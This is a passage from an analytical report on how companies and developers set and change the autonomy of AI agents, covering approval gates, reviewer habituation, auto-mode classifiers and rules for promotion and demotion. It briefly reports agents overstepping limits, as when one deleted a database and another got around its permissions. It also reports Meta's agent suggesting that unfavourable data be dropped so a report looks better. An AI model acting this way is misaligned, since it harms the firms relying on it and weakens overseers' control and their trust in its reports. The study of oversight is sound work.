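*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 487 public records of agent failures and security weaknesses. Among the 336 in which a generative AI agent acted, the share involving actual harm was 8% for agents that needed approval and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This difference mostly reflects how the records became public, so it is not strong evidence for approval gates. Events in real use nearly always involved harm, while weaknesses that researchers found and reported almost never did. Only two of the 25 records on agents that needed approval came from real use,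 compared with 33 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents.

When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full set of records to give each autonomy level the same mix of sources, the shares became 41% with approval and 45% at full autonomy. They don't consider the adjusted figures reliable either, because the approval group has so few events from real use. They also note that "controls that hold are seldom reported". An approval gate that stops a bad refund leaves no incident to record, so even a very effective gate would appear in the registry only when it failed.

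### Why firms with mature controls report more rollbacks

Sinch attributes the higher rollback rate among companies with mature guardrails, 81% against 74%, to better detection. Its product chief, Daniel Morris, reads the result less favourably, as a sign that governance is not enough. UC Today's *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* quotes him as saying that if governance were the fix, "the most mature teams would roll back less, not more".

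Better detection could easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose 90% of companies have had a serious fault in an agent. If those with mature controls noticed 90% of such faults and the average company noticed 82%, and each rolled back its agent whenever it noticed one, the two groups would report rollback rates of 81% and 74%. The same rates would also appear if both groups noticed every fault and the companies with mature controls had more faults.

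A rollback can also be a control that worked, though Morris reads it as a failure of control. The shop would report a rollback if it switched off its agent after the first wrong refund, but not if it let the agent make wrong refunds for months.

Two other explanations are possible. Companies with mature guardrails may use agents more and so have more chances of a fault. Sinch found this link in financial services, where each step up in guardrail maturity doubled a company's likelihood of being at the most advanced stage of deployment. Some companies may also have built strong controls because of an earlier rollback, which the survey would count because it asked whether an agent had *ever* been rolled back.

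Detection and wider use seem more plausible explanations than controls that do nothing, but we can't tell from the survey which is right. To find out, Sinch would need to ask how many serious failures occurred per 1,000 conversations, and whether the company or its customers found them.

### Costs and new failures

A downgrade can reduce incidents simply because the agent does less. Agents without a shell completed about half as many tasks in the simulated software firm, which left fewer tasks that could go wrong. Daley and colleagues acknowledge that Meta's narrower tools rule out some analyses to make common ones reliable. Incident counts don't measure this lost capability. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) therefore recommends tracking how often an agent declines to act and how often people override it, along with rollbacks and the cost of investigations.

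Approval gates also stop useful work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones but refused 5.9% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on permissions, compared with 120 seconds for people who had a model approve some actions.

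At the shop, where two of 200 daily refunds are wrong, a clerk with those rates would refuse about 12 correct refunds a day to stop roughly one wrong one. A trained clerk would probably do better than Yan's participants, but when nearly all requests are legitimate, even a small rate of mistaken refusals can outweigh the errors the gate prevents.

Code that replaces an agent can fail in ways the agent did not. At Microsoft, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a coded procedure could no longer read it. The system automatically returned the procedure to the mixed design, where a model could interpret the new format, and restored the coded version after several successful runs. Without that fallback, the procedure would have kept failing until an engineer fixed it.

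Restricting one part of an agent's work may also leave the harmful part unrestricted. Meta's agent can no longer make up the numbers in a report's tables, because code produces them. But in some sessions it still suggested leaving out days with unfavourable results, which can make a useless product change look successful. The conclusion of such a report would be wrong even though every number in it was correct. Meta now audits finished sessions for requests of this kind.

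Human review can also weaken over time, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing agent-written code, found that approvals rose while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments. Some reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agent more, but the study presents reduced effort as the likelier explanation. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, approval was automatic, in some cases because users had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

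A team can test whether its reviewers still catch errors without waiting for an incident. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals that the software blocks before they take effect. The shop could add a few false refund requests to the clerk's queue each week and count how many the clerk approves.

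## How autonomy levels are set in practice

Many companies give an agent little autonomy at first, so they have little to take back later. The best evidence on these starting levels comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Agents in Production* uses data collected between April and November 2025 from interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Of the teams interviewed, 14 had an agent in full production and six had one in a final pilot. Of the survey responses, 86 described systems in production or pilot use.

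### Tight limits from the start

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent migrates code to new versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and it works in a sandbox where automatic tests check its changes.

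The survey measured autonomy by how many steps an agent ran before a person stepped in. Of the 60 respondents who answered this question, 68% said at most ten, and 47% said fewer than five. This is a rough measure, because some steps matter far more than others. The shop's agent could look up an order and pay the wrong refund in two steps, while a research agent could read 50 documents without doing any harm.

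The interviewed teams limited their agents' autonomy mainly because they couldn't trust the agents to be correct. Three-quarters of the teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct answers. Seven had too few tests and relied on experts to check the output while they built more. The insurance team learns of some errors only after they have cost money or delayed a patient's approval. Five teams found that mistakes became more common as tasks grew more complex. Another common reason for limiting autonomy, given by five teams, was that the agent had to work with older systems whose security and compliance rules restricted what it could do.

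The teams also described how they limited the damage an agent could do. Six made their agents read-only. One of these agents investigates outages and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to carry it out. Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments. One team built wrapper APIs, a simplified set of functions between the agent and the production tools. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but reported that the agent could get around them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

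Replit and Railway added limits of this kind after an agent deleted a database. Pan and colleagues describe tight initial settings, and their study doesn't show that any team loosened its agent and then tightened it again. They found that prototypes ran more steps than deployed agents, and take this as a sign that teams reduce autonomy before deployment. But the prototypes and the deployed agents were different systems, and tightening an agent before release is a normal part of development. The main results also leave out retired systems, so a company that had withdrawn its only agent would not appear in them.

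Among respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent, so the limits don't mean that the teams regretted using agents. However, only 39% had made a comparison, and the percentages would fit a group of 31 people in which 12 had made one and 10 of those preferred the agent. People whose agents had made it into use were also likely to think well of them.

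The sample is also limited because Pan and colleagues found many participants through their professional networks and at events about agents, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies' policies kept their teams from taking part. All the survey questions were optional, so some results rest on about 30 answers. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The models teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are more than a year old.

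### How developers adjust oversight from task to task

A developer working alone can change an agent's autonomy several times a day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. They mostly gave it small tasks, which made watching less necessary.

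How closely developers checked an agent's code depended on what the code was for. One developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, because the design didn't matter. Another read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would base decisions on how that code worked.

Developers also set limits in response to past failures. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another had learned as "a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Watching every step was too slow, so this developer now settles the requirements, the technical specification and a detailed plan before the agent writes any code. The developer therefore makes most of the design decisions that the agent made when left alone. This is a small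 reduction in autonomy by one person, and the only evidence that it helped is the developer's own account.

Other developers hardly chose a level. One used the tool's default mode and had never looked closely at the settings. Another worked with an agent that a different team had set up.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check an agent depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers therefore advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. For example, if a shop's clerk approves 50 refunds in a row on a busy Friday, toolmakers shouldn't assume that the clerk no longer wants to see them.

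A larger survey suggests that how much autonomy an agent gets depends much more on the developer than on the type of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. The researchers used a simpler scale than Feng and colleagues' five-level one, which people in the pilot had found hard to interpret. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%.

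The two findings are compatible. Some of the remaining 70% of the variation could come from developers who each treat the activities differently, and some from broad categories like "testing", which covers both throwaway prototypes and payment systems. Still, a company that leaves the choice to its developers should expect the same kind of work to get very different levels of oversight.

Wu and colleagues also asked whether people knew of security or privacy incidents, or worrying practices, involving agents. Among those who did, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, and some other difference between the groups may explain the gap. But the survey doesn't support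 the idea that hearing about other people's incidents makes developers more careful. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

### Experience usually raises autonomy

Usage records show that people gradually give an agent more autonomy as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the tool asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

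Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as users shifting from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The agent still gains autonomy overall, because an interruption affects one turn, while automatic approval covers a whole session.

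Growing trust may not fully explain this. Some people probably wanted automatic approval from the start and took a while to find the setting. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using Claude Code before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Knowledge of the subject has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. The agent took about five actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. Some of that gap comes from differences in the work, but among sessions with similar tasks, occupations, months and models, each step up the scale was still associated with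 9% more actions, or 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

As they gain experience, people who write software with agents therefore seem to raise the agents' autonomy more often than they lower it. This may not be true of a company whose agent deals with customers. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in fields like law and medicine, where checking an answer can take a lot of effort.

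### Four parties and one setting

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. Employers also influence it. Anthropic makes both the model and the tool in Claude Code, but the two often come from separate companies, as when PocketOS ran Claude inside Cursor.

| Party | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How readily the model stops to ask | Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous |
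| Tool vendor | The default mode and what triggers a prompt | Cursor made Auto-review its default |
| Employer | The modes and credentials available to staff | Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees |
| User | The mode for a session, standing permissions and interruptions | A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed |

Model makers also influence an agent's autonomy by shaping how often it stops to ask the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This works only when the model detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

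The parties that set an agent's autonomy can also overrule one another. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered programs such as Python that can run any code. Anthropic says that auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, ignores such broad rules while it is on. An employer's administrators can choose a different default or switch auto mode off for everyone.

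The same decision can raise autonomy for one person's agent and restrict another's. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, in which a classifier can block an agent's actions, because engineers who were tired of prompts were bypassing all the checks. The switch gave more autonomy to the agents of engineers who had been approving every command, but restricted the agents of those who had been bypassing the checks. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one block.

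Companies other than an agent's user, employer, vendor or model maker can also impose limits. Google's new terms and Railway's undo period apply regardless of what those parties prefer.

No one party necessarily sees everything that limits an agent's autonomy. When a customer builds its own agent on Claude, Anthropic sees separate requests that it can't reliably join into sessions, and it can't tell whether a person reviews the results later. Anthropic estimates that 80% of the tool calls in these requests come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Claude assessed each request to produce that estimate, and it often overestimated how much people were involved.

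### Rules for earning and losing autonomy

In the named cases, companies usually restricted an agent because of one bad event, while users of Claude Code gave it more freedom as they got used to it. Neither practice requires anyone to measure how reliable the agent is. Several papers from 2026 propose rules to tie autonomy to measured results.

The most exact rule comes from Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*. It applies to one skill at a time and uses the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a batch that a reviewer had to correct. The agent can move up a level only if

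ρ<sub>now</sub> < ρ<sub>three batches earlier</sub> and ρ<sub>now</sub> ≤ τ

where τ is a limit chosen in advance. If the company has a reliable automatic scorer, enough of the outputs must also pass it, and in every case a person must authorise the promotion. The agent moves down automatically when the correction rate exceeds a separate limit or when its inputs become too unlike those it has handled before.

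Suppose the shop's clerk reviews refunds in batches of 100 and corrects six, four, three and then one. If the threshold τ is 2%, the agent qualifies, and the manager can let it pay refunds without approval. But a clerk who has stopped reading the requests would produce equally good figures. Because of this weakness, Weber and Taneja also recommend testing reviewers with planted errors.

A second problem is that the clerk no longer reviews every refund after the promotion, so the shop has to audit a sample to know whether the agent is getting worse. If the shop audits 20 of its 200 daily refunds, it might demote the agent when more than three in a batch of 100 audited refunds are wrong. With a steady error rate of 1%, this would happen by chance in about one batch in 54, or roughly every nine months. If the error rate rose to 3%, the demotion would take two weeks on average, and the agent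 would pay about 84 wrong refunds in that time. Auditing more refunds would shorten the delay but use up some of the labour the promotion was meant to save.

In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) propose five autonomy levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and releasing it unattended. An agent must meet targets to reach each level for a given type of task. At the second-highest level, where agents build on each other's work, they propose that at least 95% of the tasks an agent marks as complete should have been independently checked after the last edit. The agent would lose its level automatically if its results worsened, for example after a model upgrade.

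Current agents may be a long way from that target. Khan and K S analysed 45 sessions from one developer and found such a check for only 136 of 322 completed tasks (42%). Their prototype records only whether a check ran, so an agent could meet the target even if every test failed. They list recording the results as a necessary improvement. The prototype observes agents but can't restrict them, because the part that would enforce the levels doesn't exist yet.

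Some of these schemes deliberately make autonomy harder to raise than to lower. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), like Weber and Taneja, requires a person to authorise each increase but lets the system reduce autonomy without permission. This makes sense when wrongly promoting an agent does more harm than wrongly demoting one. Demoting a reliable agent wastes some of a clerk's time, whereas the shop that promotes an unreliable one pays out money it may not get back.

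*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) suggests a simpler arrangement, in which a team writes down the autonomy level for each type of task and revises it with experience. In its invented example, an agent updates software components on its own but needs an approved plan before it changes the login system. The team reviews these levels after a quarter in which the updates caused no incident. At one update a week, that is 13 updates, which is only enough to rule out failure rates above about 21%.

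No company appears to have reported using a complete scheme of this kind, with measured results for both promotion and demotion. Weber and Taneja tested a different part of their system, on 40 to 60 prompts in each set-up, with a model grading the answers. The closest rule in wide use is a narrow one in Claude Code, which returns to manual approval if the auto mode classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. However, the vendor, employer or user switches auto mode on without the agent having to earn it through a good record. The rule also returns control to people, who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment. A user who suddenly starts seeing prompts may pay more attention to them, though.

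Microsoft's network system counts an agent's successes at a task before it changes how the task runs. When the agent has a good record, the system moves the work from the model into code, which leaves the agent with fewer decisions to make.

### Whether the limits will last

Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. Another view is that companies limit agents because models have been unreliable, and that the limits will loosen as models improve. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In general use, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust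 and product changes also contributed.

Anthropic sells these agents, so it benefits when people use them more. It also compares those 45 minutes with an estimate by the research group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two numbers measure different things. A shop wouldn't let an agent pay refunds without supervision if it succeeded only half the time.

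*Trace2Policy* (2026), which describes a system for auditing shipping records, also treats close review as temporary. People still check every case, but the researchers expect confident decisions to skip review as accuracy improves. Coded rules make the decisions and the language model is switched off, so less human review would give more autonomy to the rules rather than to a model. When the researchers let the model handle 13–20% of cases, accuracy fell on all three of their benchmarks.

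Others argue that tight limits are good design and will remain useful after models improve. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement could remain as a deliberate principle. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a platform for building recommendation systems at the scale of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The platform restricts its agent to fixed decision points. The paper argues that autonomy, predictability and efficiency compete for the same engineering and review time, about three to six person-months for each new business line plus 40 to 80 hours of review a month. A better model might need less review, but its results would still need to be predictable.

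Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects. A toolmaker can provide all of these without changing the model.

Which side is right depends largely on which causes of the limits a better model would remove. A better model should make fewer mistakes on complex tasks, and it could help write missing tests. But the insurance team would still have to wait for some errors to show up, and someone would still have to change the old systems whose rules keep agents out. Limits on the number of steps will therefore probably loosen first in programming, where a test can expose a mistake within minutes. Limits on payments and deletions are likely to last longer, because even a rare mistake can be expensive and hard to undo.
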